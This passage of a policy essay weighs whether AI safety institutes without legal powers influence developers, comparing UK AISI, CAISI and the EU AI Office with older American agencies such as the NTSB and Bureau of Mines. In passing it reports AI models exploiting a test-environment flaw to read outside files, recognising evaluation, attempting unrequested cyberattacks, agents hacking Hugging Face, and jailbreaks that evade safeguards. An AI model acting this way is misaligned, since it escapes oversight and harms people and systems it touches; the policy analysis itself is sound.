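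Suppose giving early access costs a developer £5 million a year in staff time and the risk of leaks, and a law would cost it £200 million (invented figures). If refusing makes the chance of a law 10 per cent and cooperating makes it 5 per cent, cooperating saves an expected £10 million, which is more than it costs. If ministers rule out a law, both chances fall to about zero and so does the saving. The saving also disappears if a law is certain whatever companies do, although a cooperative company might still hope to influence its contents.

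The threat of legislation works best when ministers clearly could legislate but would prefer not to. An institute makes the threat more believable, because the government would already have the testers it needs to enforce a law soon after passing it.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is only partly consistent with this. Anthropic offered the EU access to the model two months before the AI Office's powers began, and the approaching powers may well have encouraged the offer. But Britain had already tested the model without any such powers, so goodwill and a record of useful work had been enough to secure access there.

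Developers can also threaten to withhold a product from a country whose law they dislike, and British ministers take that possibility very seriously.

### Britain keeps the option and hesitates to use it

British politicians have been discussing an AI law for almost as long as UK AISI has existed. In May 2024, after reports that the institute could not get some models before release, Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, said in Computer Weekly that the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. He told ministers much the same thing.

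By that September the new Labour government was reportedly drafting a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Sixteen companies had made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May, promising to assess their models' risks, define which risks would be intolerable, and set out what they would do if a model crossed that threshold. The Tony Blair Institute's paper warned that not all of these promises would translate easily into law. The government never introduced the bill, and the plan to compel testing lapsed.

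In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers who wanted to maintain the threat of legislation without committing to it would make statements like these.

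On 18 November, Byrne's committee went further and asked for statutory powers over developers and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The government currently has no general power to obtain a model, make a developer report an incident or halt a model's deployment, and the committee counted each missing power as a gap. It also thought Britain might need to give developers a legal duty to prevent harm.

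The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, turned down the central request on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports that Reynolds thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. He thought the main danger was that Britain would lose access to the best models. Officials similarly fear that UK AISI would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

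Reynolds was talking about losing products that British companies and public services use, including to defend themselves against cyberattacks, while the officials were talking about losing the tests that UK AISI carries out before a product's release. A law could easily cause one loss without the other. For example, a developer that wanted British customers might hand over its models as the law required but become much less forthcoming about everything else.

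There is some evidence on the first kind of loss. Smith, who is wary of new British powers, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. If the AI Act explained the whole difference, a similar law in Britain would lead developers to delay or withhold another 4 releases in every 100. The true effect is probably smaller, because the EU has other digital laws that Britain lacks. But it could be larger, because the AI Office has only recently begun to enforce the Act, and Britain is a smaller market that developers could more easily do without.

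The second kind of loss has already happened without a law. The White House's request in September cut off UK AISI's early access for 17 days, although Britain had been as accommodating as it could be. Avoiding legislation therefore doesn't protect access very well, but it may still be better than legislating if a law would end access permanently.

Reynolds has a stronger argument about the limits of a national law. Byrne correctly replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, but the law would not cover a developer that trained a dangerous model in California and never offered it to British customers. This is a good reason to want an international agreement as well, which Burnham is seeking through the G20. It is a weaker reason for having no British law, since most frontier developers want to sell in Britain.

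Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had called for more in Doha the day before Reynolds spoke. She said that independent testing before release should become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared more than £2 trillion of yearly spending on AI worldwide with UK AISI's £80 million, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one.

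Meanwhile, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI developers. The bill covers essential services such as energy, water and health. On Smith's reading, the new clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere, require developers to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose, which is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. It adds that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry will follow.

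The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and a week later Burnham promised to pass it. Reynolds's refusal is compatible with this clause if ministers use the power only after incidents, or only for suppliers to essential services. Much will depend on which tests the regulations require developers to run and what they define as an incident. UK AISI's staff are better placed than anyone else in government to draft these rules. If ministers ask them to, that will be the first real evidence that the institute speeds up lawmaking.

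If the chance of a law in the worked example is only 10 per cent, two extra years of the law add £200 million in expected value, which is less than the institute costs. The chance has to be above 12.5 per cent for the institute to pay for itself in this way alone. Ministers therefore reduce the value of the institute's expertise when they repeatedly rule out a law.

### The United States acted without waiting for a regulator

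In 2026, the American government used legal force against a frontier developer before it had a law written for that purpose. CAISI's role in the year's main measures is hard to find.

An executive order in June created no licensing requirement but called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. CAISI seems well suited to a role in the framework because its main job is testing models by agreement. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the testing CAISI does or whether anyone follows its advice.

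On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. CAISI is part of the department, but the power to do this came from export law. There is no public evidence that a CAISI test prompted the controls or that CAISI set the conditions for lifting them.

The government then became involved in deciding who could use new models. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC it was not. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the combined result is licensing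 in practice.

In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. CAISI could help write those standards, since its parent agency, NIST, has long experience of such work. But the companies will hire the auditors, so the accord gives CAISI no obvious role in the audits.

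The American case fits poorly with the option-value argument. The government could act quickly because it already had broad powers over exports and the leading developers were in the United States. It doesn't appear to have needed years of preparation in a testing institute. Such preparation might still have made the action less crude. With good test results, officials could have told a company which safeguard to strengthen and allowed the model's release once it had done so, instead of taking two products offline worldwide. This would have helped only if the officials with the power to act had consulted the institute.

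### An evaluator with powers

The EU AI Office both tests general-purpose models and enforces the law on them. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026, so it could demand more information when it thought OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered too little about that summer's incidents. UK AISI has no such power and could only have asked again.

This shows that legal powers bring in information, but not yet that they make models safer, because there is no public case of the Office fining a developer or ordering one to change a model. Four months is too short a time to judge the Office on that. Companies may also have made changes before August so that the Office would find nothing wrong, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about them.

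The Office began enforcement with about a third as many people as UK AISI has specialists, though the counts may not cover the same kinds of staff. Still, passing a law doesn't seem to produce the expertise to enforce it, which is the part of Narayan's factory story that applies best here.

### One body or two

Byrne's committee and the Tony Blair Institute's paper both argue against making UK AISI a regulator. The paper compares it to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which are respected because they measure things and don't punish anyone. It predicts that companies would be less open with a body that could penalise them. It suggests the National Data Guardian as a model, who issues guidance on health and care data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers.

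Separation also protects the quality of the science. A regulator that has approved a model has a reason to avoid finding out later that it was dangerous. Its lawyers may also want every test to meet the standard of evidence in court, which would slow exploratory work and discourage staff from publishing uncertain findings. UK AISI stated its doubts openly in its letter to the Prime Minister. A body that expected developers' lawyers to quote the letter against it might have left those doubts out or not written at all.

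However, separating the institute from the regulator may not reassure developers as much as supporters hope. The paper also wants UK AISI to share information with regulators, partly so that they can hold companies to their safety commitments. Developers would soon notice that whatever they told the institute could reach the regulator. British officials evidently expect this, since they fear that UK AISI would lose its access if a new regulator were created, and they don't assume that keeping the two separate would prevent it.

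Few people can test a frontier model well, and splitting the work also uses more of them. A regulator without any of them would have to rely on documents that companies chose to give it, which can lack detail. Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A combined body could notice such gaps and demand the missing material on the same day.

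A sensible compromise would give a regulator the power to obtain models. UK AISI would test them on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator would decide what to do about the results. South Korea already divides the work in roughly this way, with a ministry holding the powers and an institute providing technical support. UK AISI would no longer need companies' permission to test their models, so it would have less to lose by being associated with a regulator.

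An institute that became a regulator would still lose some of the help that developers give voluntarily. UK AISI's weekly work with OpenAI in 2025 depended on the company's goodwill. A statute could require a developer to hand over a model and answer questions, but it would be much harder to require its engineers to volunteer which part of the safeguards worried them most.

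## Older agencies that influenced industry without regulatory powers

The oldest AI safety institutes are three years old, so this section uses several older American agencies to show what an agency without powers achieves over decades. These agencies persuaded companies and regulators to make many cheap repairs within a few years. Expensive changes usually required a law, which often passed only after a disaster.

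| Body | What it could compel | Who had to respond | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Evidence and testimony | The Secretary of Transportation | Recipients adopted most recommendations, including automatic train control | Usually several years, but 51 for train control |
| Chemical Safety Board | Evidence and testimony | Two federal regulators | Many plants made repairs, but there was no national rule on explosive dust | The workplace regulator dropped the dust rule 11 years after the first request |
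| Bureau of Mines | Nothing until 1941, then entry to mines | Nobody at first | Safer explosives and methods, then federal enforcement | 31 years to inspection, 42 to lasting powers of enforcement |
| Bureau of Chemistry | Nothing from American food makers before 1906 | Nobody | A national food and drug law | 23 years under one chief chemist |
| NIST, through its cybersecurity framework | Nothing | Nobody at first, federal agencies from 2017 | Wide use, with an unknown effect on breaches | Three years to a federal requirement |

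### Accident investigators with a right to evidence

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It works out the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline to make them. Under the U.S. Code, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence, so an airline can't withhold a maintenance record the way a developer can withhold a model from an AI institute.

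Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully separate in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that an accident may expose failings in the department's own regulation, which investigators who worked for the department might hesitate to point out.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything accepted and reasons for anything refused, and the NTSB puts it online. DOT (2026), the department's internal order, shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The Secretary is free to refuse, but reporters and bereaved families will read the reasons if the same accident happens again.

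By the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives almost the same rate for every year from 1988 (80.5 per cent) to 2008 (82.2 per cent). Each figure probably covers every recommendation up to that year, and a running total changes slowly, so the steady rate may hide larger changes from year to year.

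The rate also leaves out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the NTSB was dissatisfied with the response to 197 open recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard. The road-safety regulator had 62 of these and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 60. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had been closed as unacceptable or replaced after a later crash.

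In these figures, a recommendation to reword a manual counts as much as one to re-equip every railway. The cheaper changes can still save lives. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard, because a part called a lock ring was missing from its controls. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes how the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual and warned every operator about unapproved parts. The NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026. The case is encouraging for AI institutes because the manufacturer was foreign, though Canada's aviation regulator had also received recommendations.

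At the other extreme, an NTSB recommendation on train control took almost four decades to become law. After two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people, the NTSB recommended an early form of what is now called positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. According to ISHN's *Anniversary of fatal train crash and PTC still elusive*, Congress required the system only after another crash killed 25 people at Chatsworth, California, in September 2008. Congress passed the law within weeks of that crash.

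Railways then missed deadlines in 2015 and 2018 for installing train control. They finished on 31 December 2020, after what NTSB's *Letter to CEOs of the Class I railroads* calls a "multi-billion-dollar effort". By then the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that train control would have prevented, a total it recorded when it closed its last recommendations on the subject (NTSB, 2021). NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) put the deaths in such accidents at almost 300.

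Some of the 51 years were unavoidable because the electronics of 1969 were crude and expensive. But the railways needed 12 years to install the system even after the law required it, so another few decades of recommendations probably would not have been enough.

The response to the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, followed a similar pattern. That March, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about helicopters flying too close to aircraft using one of the airport's runways, and the Secretary acted immediately. Its final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations, some of which would require new equipment. Six months later, the NTSB's chair complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the serious gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

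The NTSB follows up on its recommendations. When Congress was considering rival bills after the collision, the NTSB published a comparison of their terms with its own recommendations. The comparison showed that the ALERT Act would not require equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. An AI institute could do the same for a bill on frontier AI, if ministers allowed it to.

### The same design for chemical plants

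The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. Congress authorized it in 1990 and designed it much like the NTSB. It can subpoena evidence but can't order repairs. The environmental and workplace regulators have 180 days to answer its recommendations, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB's.

By December 2026 the CSB had made 1,061 recommendations and closed 88 per cent of them. The closure rate doesn't measure success, because the board can also close a recommendation when the recipient refuses or the plant shuts down. But an older breakdown, the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, shows that recipients had done what the board wanted, or better, in 523 of 599 closed cases (87 per cent), a slightly higher rate than the NTSB's.

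The CSB has had less success with recommendations that would bind a whole industry. In 2006 it asked OSHA, the workplace regulator, for a national standard on combustible dust, which can explode in places like sugar refineries and grain mills. In 2013 the CSB voted that OSHA's response to four dust recommendations was unacceptable, and in 2017 OSHA dropped the standard from its agenda. So a regulator with a legal duty to reply to a recommendation can still go more than a decade without adopting it, particularly if few people outside the industry are watching.

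The board has had more success with a single company. In May 2017 dust explosions at Didion Milling's plant in Wisconsin killed five workers. In August 2025 the board announced that Didion had not carried out nine recommendations, as reported in Chemical Processing's *CSB Says Didion Milling Has Not Implemented Safety Fixes* (2025). A year later Didion had carried out all of them, according to AIHA's *Site of 2017 Combustible Dust Explosions Implements CSB Recommendations* (2026).

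The timing suggests that naming the company helped. But Didion had also pleaded guilty to federal crimes connected with the explosions, so it had other reasons to want a better record. According to a headline listed beside CSB's *The Next Accident Awaits*, the board made a similar announcement in October 2026 about Yenkin-Majestic, whose Ohio plant had a fatal explosion. It is too early to know whether that company will respond the same way.

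The CSB's survival is less certain than the NTSB's. Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that the president was trying for the sixth time to end the board's funding. The White House argued that the board duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, and that its independence from the president is unconstitutional. Only two of the board's five seats were filled. Days earlier, a tank had ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people, and the board had sent investigators who might run out of money before they finished.

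Congress has repeatedly saved the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports that both chambers approved $14 million for the board by large majorities in January 2026. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, lobbied to keep the board and called its reports "a valuable resource", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The CSB was still releasing safety videos in November.

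The CSB and the NTSB have nearly the same legal powers, so the difference in their standing must have other causes. The CSB has roughly a tenth of the NTSB's budget and has sent teams to fewer than 200 incidents in its history. It protects mostly plant workers and their neighbours, so members of Congress have less personal stake in its work than in the NTSB's, which makes their own flights safer.

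### Coal mines before and after enforcement

The Bureau of Mines is the best case for comparing advice with orders, because it did the same job for decades while its powers gradually increased. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 coal miners, the worst mining disaster in American history. Congress created the bureau in 1910 to study such accidents but expressly denied it any authority to inspect or supervise mines.

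The bureau trained rescue teams and set off explosions in an experimental mine to show that coal dust alone could explode. It urged operators to spread powdered rock in their tunnels, which stops a coal-dust explosion from travelling. Manufacturers sent it explosives to test because mines and some states wanted products on its "permissible" list. AI developers would have a similar reason to submit their models to an institute if buyers made purchases conditional on its tests.

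A run of disasters in 1940, beginning with 91 deaths at Bartley, West Virginia, persuaded Congress in 1941 to give the bureau's inspectors the right to enter mines. They still couldn't order an operator to do anything. Inspectors repeatedly reported dangerous coal dust at a mine in Centralia, Illinois, and in March 1947 the dust exploded and killed 111 men.

Congress gave the bureau lasting enforcement powers in 1952, after an explosion in West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 people. Inspectors could now order miners out of some dangerous mines, but the law exempted small mines and dealt mainly with the causes of large disasters. After 78 miners died at Farmington, West Virginia, in November 1968, a 1969 law required fines for all violations and at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine.

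The rates below use the death and employment counts that the Mine Safety and Health Administration, today's regulator, publishes for coal mining.

| Year | Federal powers over coal mines | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | None, and no bureau | 4.8 |
| 1910 | Research only | 3.9 |
| 1940 | Research only | 2.6 |
| 1952 | Inspection since 1941, enforcement just beginning | 1.4 |
| 1968 | Limited enforcement | 2.3 |
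| 1980 | Frequent inspections, orders and fines | 0.5 |

The death rate among miners fell by a third in the 30 years when the agency only did research. It then fell by nearly half in 12 years, and for most of that time inspectors could enter mines but not give orders. Access without enforcement may not explain all of this faster decline, because the miners' union was at its strongest in those years, and inspectors' findings were more useful when the union could act on them. In 1946, for example, the government seized the mines during a strike and agreed a safety code with the union.

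Limited enforcement did not lower the rate further. The Farmington explosion raised the 1968 rate, but without its 78 deaths the rate would still have been 1.7, higher than in 1952. After the 1969 law, the rate fell by more than three-quarters in 12 years.

No single row of the table is strong evidence, because machines replaced miners, surface mining (which is safer) grew, and a rate per miner ignores how many days each miner worked. The record still fits the view that research helps, that access helps more if somebody can use it, and that the largest gains require broad enforcement. More than 60,000 American coal miners died at work between 1910 and 1940, while the bureau had no powers.

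### Wiley and the food law of 1906

Harvey Wiley became chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture in 1883. His office, later called the Bureau of Chemistry, gained some powers over imported food, but it couldn't stop an American company from selling adulterated food to Americans. From 1887 it published a long series of bulletins on what was really in products such as butter, spices and wine.

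In December 1902 Wiley began feeding preservatives to about a dozen healthy young volunteers. They ate free meals in the bureau's basement, first without the preservative, then with it, then without it again, while his staff recorded their weight and symptoms. Over five years he tested substances including borax, formaldehyde and benzoic acid. Newspapers called the volunteers the Poison Squad and followed them closely.

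The trials were weak science by modern standards because they were small and had no separate group eating untreated food. A panel of scientists appointed by President Theodore Roosevelt later disagreed with Wiley about benzoate, and food makers still use it. But the trials were excellent publicity, because anyone could understand that a young man felt ill after eating borax.

About a hundred food and drug bills had failed in Congress since 1879. The Pure Food and Drug Act became law on 30 June 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its description of Chicago's meatpacking plants. The act banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade and gave Wiley's bureau the job of testing for violations. The bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration.

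Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, gives Wiley much of the credit. He argues that an agency with a reputation for unmatched skill and supporters in many different groups can lead politicians to pass a law they would not otherwise have passed. Wiley had the support of state food chemists, doctors, women's clubs and some manufacturers. A politician who opposed the bureau would have annoyed all of them, and no single party or industry controlled the coalition.

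Coppin and High (1999) are much less admiring of Wiley in *The Politics of Purity*. They argue that he was building a role for his bureau and worked with companies that wanted the law to hurt their competitors. Makers of straight whiskey, for example, hoped the law would stop cheaper blends from being sold as whiskey. They also think Wiley favoured his allies when he enforced the law.

The two accounts agree that the bureau helped bring about the law and differ mainly on whom it served. Both could be right, since a coalition can include people who want safe food and people who want fewer rivals. An AI institute that looks for allies will probably find some among the large developers, who could afford costly safety tests more easily than a start-up or an open-weight competitor. It should be most careful about those allies when their commercial interests match its findings.

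### A voluntary framework for cybersecurity

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework for essential services such as power and banking. NIST published it a year later. The first version had five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. A revision in February 2024 added a sixth, governance. President Trump made the framework compulsory for federal agencies in May 2017, just over three years after it was published.

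Estimates of how many other organisations use the framework are rough. The research firm Gartner estimated use at 30 per cent of American organisations in 2015 and predicted 50 per cent by 2020. In a 2016 survey of security professionals by the software company Tenable, 29 per cent said their organisation used it. "Using" the framework can mean anything from borrowing its headings to rebuilding a security programme around it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the agencies responsible for the 16 essential sectors had measured adoption in only three of them.

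Even less is known about whether the framework prevents breaches. There seems to be no good study that compares organisations using it with similar ones that don't. Such a study would be difficult because careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework, and companies that monitor their networks well discover more breaches. In 2020, three years after the federal order, Russian hackers were found to have entered at least nine federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. This shows that requiring agencies to use the framework doesn't guarantee their security, though one failure doesn't show that the framework is useless.

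The framework spread a common vocabulary to thousands of organisations quickly and cheaply because it set no minimum level of security, so adopting it committed them to little. AI institutes that write similar guidance should expect the same tradeoff between strictness and speed of adoption.

### What gave these agencies influence

Four conditions recur in these histories, and AI institutes meet them unevenly.

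The two accident boards could compel information, so companies couldn't stop an investigation by withholding evidence, and the boards had less need to stay on good terms with them. Among the AI bodies, only the EU AI Office has this power. The amendment to Britain's cyber security bill might allow compulsory tests, but ministers would hold that power. Other institutes depend on what developers choose to show them, as Britain's Huawei centre did in its early years.

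The older agencies also benefited when a regulator was required to respond to them. South Korea has a ministry that could act on its institute's findings, and the EU AI Office can act on its own findings. Britain has no general regulator of frontier developers, and no one is legally required to respond to UK AISI's findings.

Parliament could create that duty without creating a regulator. A short law could require any developer selling in Britain to state within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, whether it will fix a serious flaw that UK AISI has reported. A developer that refused would have to give its reasons, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. The NTSB's record suggests this would speed up inexpensive fixes, but the dust standard suggests it would do little for expensive ones unless the public was paying attention.

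Visible disasters did the most to turn advice into law, but they are also the least desirable condition. The mine explosions at Monongah and Farmington and the train collision at Chatsworth were small enough for the country to recover from, and each led to a law that made similar accidents less likely. The first clear AI disaster might be the catastrophe that the institute was supposed to prevent.

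Public pressure may have to come from smaller incidents. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 caused an outcry without mass casualties, and UK AISI could investigate such events much as the NTSB investigates a near-collision. Wiley's trials are also encouraging, because they alarmed the public before anyone had counted the deaths from preservatives. An institute could give similar demonstrations, but its methods should be sounder than Wiley's, since developers would attack any weakness.

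The last condition is a reputation among professionals that politicians can't ignore without harming themselves politically. UK AISI probably has the strongest such reputation of any AI institute. Other evaluators use its software, developers have thanked it publicly, and prime ministers from both main parties have praised it. CAISI can draw on NIST's much older reputation. The smaller institutes have had less time to earn one and have published less work.

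But developers' praise is unreliable support, because they can withdraw it when a finding would cost them money. Wiley could rely on doctors, state officials and clubs with members in every congressional district. UK AISI's support comes mostly from researchers, officials and a small number of MPs, and none of the AI institutes is backed by a large membership organization.

### The agencies people forget

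These cases make influence without powers look more common than it probably is. People write histories of Wiley because his law passed, and they study the NTSB because it is respected. An agency that published careful reports for ten years and changed nothing is unlikely to be studied. Nobody seems to have made a full list of such agencies, so the share that influenced industry is unknown.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports over 23 years on subjects from missile defence to lie detectors. It had skilled staff and a good reputation among scientists, and other countries copied it.

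Congress's Office of Technology Assessment tried to avoid political fights by setting out options without recommending one. *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (Bimber 1996) describes this neutrality as a strategy for surviving in a legislature where the party in control could change. It worked for two decades, until Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, critics called its reports slow, and it closed in September 1995.

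It could not compel companies to change, and no regulator had to respond to it. Its reports rarely followed a disaster that voters remembered. Scientists valued it, but too few people outside Congress would notice if it disappeared. The CSB has had a smaller budget and a more hostile White House, but it has survived, partly because plants keep exploding and the industry wants to know the causes.

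The Bureau of Mines closed in early 1996, within months of the Office of Technology Assessment, after Congress withdrew funding from both. Other agencies had already taken over mine safety enforcement, and Congress moved the bureau's safety research elsewhere, so miners kept most of their protection. Nobody took over the Office of Technology Assessment's work on the same scale for many years.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the 1972 act that created it. This weakens the argument that institutes avoid political trouble by having no powers. An agency that can't give orders makes fewer enemies, but fewer people may need it to exist. CAISI is particularly exposed because Congress never authorised its predecessor in law, though the office's example shows that even a law gives limited protection.

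## The objection that powerless institutes lend credit to self-regulation

Some critics think an institute without powers can be worse than no institute. A developer that volunteers for government tests looks responsible, and a minister who can point to the tests has less reason to propose a law. Companies then go on setting and enforcing their own rules, with what looks like government approval.

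This objection usually combines three separate claims, that institutes make companies look safer than they are, come to share the companies' outlook, and make binding law less likely. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For example, an institute with independent scientists could still give a minister an excuse for not legislating, and one that shared the companies' outlook might not convince anyone that the companies were safe.

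### Whether a government test makes a model look safer

The claim about false reassurance has three premises:

1. Developers tell the public that a government body tested their model.
2. Buyers, journalists or politicians take this for something closer to approval than it was.
3. They then check less, or demand less, than they otherwise would.

Researchers could test the second premise by showing two groups of buyers the same description of a model, adding a sentence about government testing for one group, and seeing whether that group asks fewer questions. Nobody seems to have done this. The claim would be weaker if developers reported the institutes' bad findings as fully as the good ones, because readers would then have little to misread.

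Developers mostly mention the institutes' tests in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model about its abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, said that the American and British institutes had tested the model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but gave no results. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) disclosed that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks, one of which "evades all layers of mitigations and is being patched". OpenAI had therefore released the model with a known way past its defences. The card left out what the institutes had learned about the model's ability to help with biological weapons. In September, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 went further and reported UK AISI's findings about the model's behaviour, including signs that it often recognised when it was being tested.

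Disclosure stopped improving in 2026. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that an external partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity" without naming the partner or giving the partner's own rating. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credited "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", a phrase that doesn't identify the testers.

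OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the clearest example of using a government test as reassurance. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, he confirmed that OpenAI had gone through the standard testing process with the government and that the government had asked for no changes. Readers could easily mistake this for clearance, but a voluntary tester can't require changes, and UK AISI's published tests of the same model found it attempting cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

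Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found, what the company did about it, or whether the institute thought that was enough. Readers have few other ways to check a company's claims. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research laboratory Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's internal methods.

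An institute can comment on all this only if its ministers and its agreement with the company both allow it. UK AISI published on GPT-6 Astra, but for most models the public has only the developer's account of the government's tests.

Governments also provide some of the reassurance themselves. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says UK AISI's work gives the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The government's announcement of the same report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that testers could get past every system's safeguards, then adds that "huge strides are being made". Both statements may be accurate, but a reader in a hurry will probably remember the second.

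There is good evidence that companies and ministers use the tests to reassure people, but it is still a guess that anyone checks less as a result.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

When UK AISI was six months old, *Safety first?* (2024) argued forcefully that voluntary testing suits companies. It was published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, whose staff had interviewed dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations.

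They argued that a company controls which version of a model the testers see and can change it afterwards. Small changes can remove safety features, so testers may learn little about the product people use. They called this a "bait-and-switch". Testers usually had to send queries from outside and couldn't examine the training data. Commercial incentives also led companies to favour tests of performance and of problems that might embarrass them over tests for problems that might do more harm to society.

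The paper compared this to testing a new drug by standards set by its manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It concluded that a testing regime is "only meaningful" when the law gives someone power to approve products before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's fuller report, *Under the radar?* (2024), noted that plans for safe AI in several countries had come to centre on these evaluations. It recommended certification for outside testers and possible powers for regulators to block a release, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

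Elliot Jones, one of that report's authors, said on a Lawfare podcast that companies had told the researchers they would love regulators to specify which evaluations they needed. So at least some developers found the freedom of a voluntary system less convenient than the criticism implies.

Access has improved a good deal since 2024. UK AISI has worked with unreleased safeguards and with model versions without the usual guardrails, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed flaws it reported. The phrase "only meaningful" was therefore too strong. The worry about versions was better founded, since UK AISI could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

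The Ada Lovelace Institute has changed its emphasis too. In August 2025 it wanted a future AI bill to settle who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but still saw a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. It wanted a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. This is a better criticism than the 2024 one because the institute accepts that the testers are good and focuses on what happens when a company disagrees with them.

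### Whether institutes come to think like developers

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry bends a public body towards its own interests. Bribery is the crude form. In the subtler form, often called cultural capture, officials come to see problems as the industry sees them because they share its training, its friends and its idea of who is clever. Applied to the institutes, the claim has these premises:

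1. The institute depends on developers for access, staff or money.
2. This dependence changes what its staff test or how they describe the results.
3. The changes favour the companies at the public's expense.

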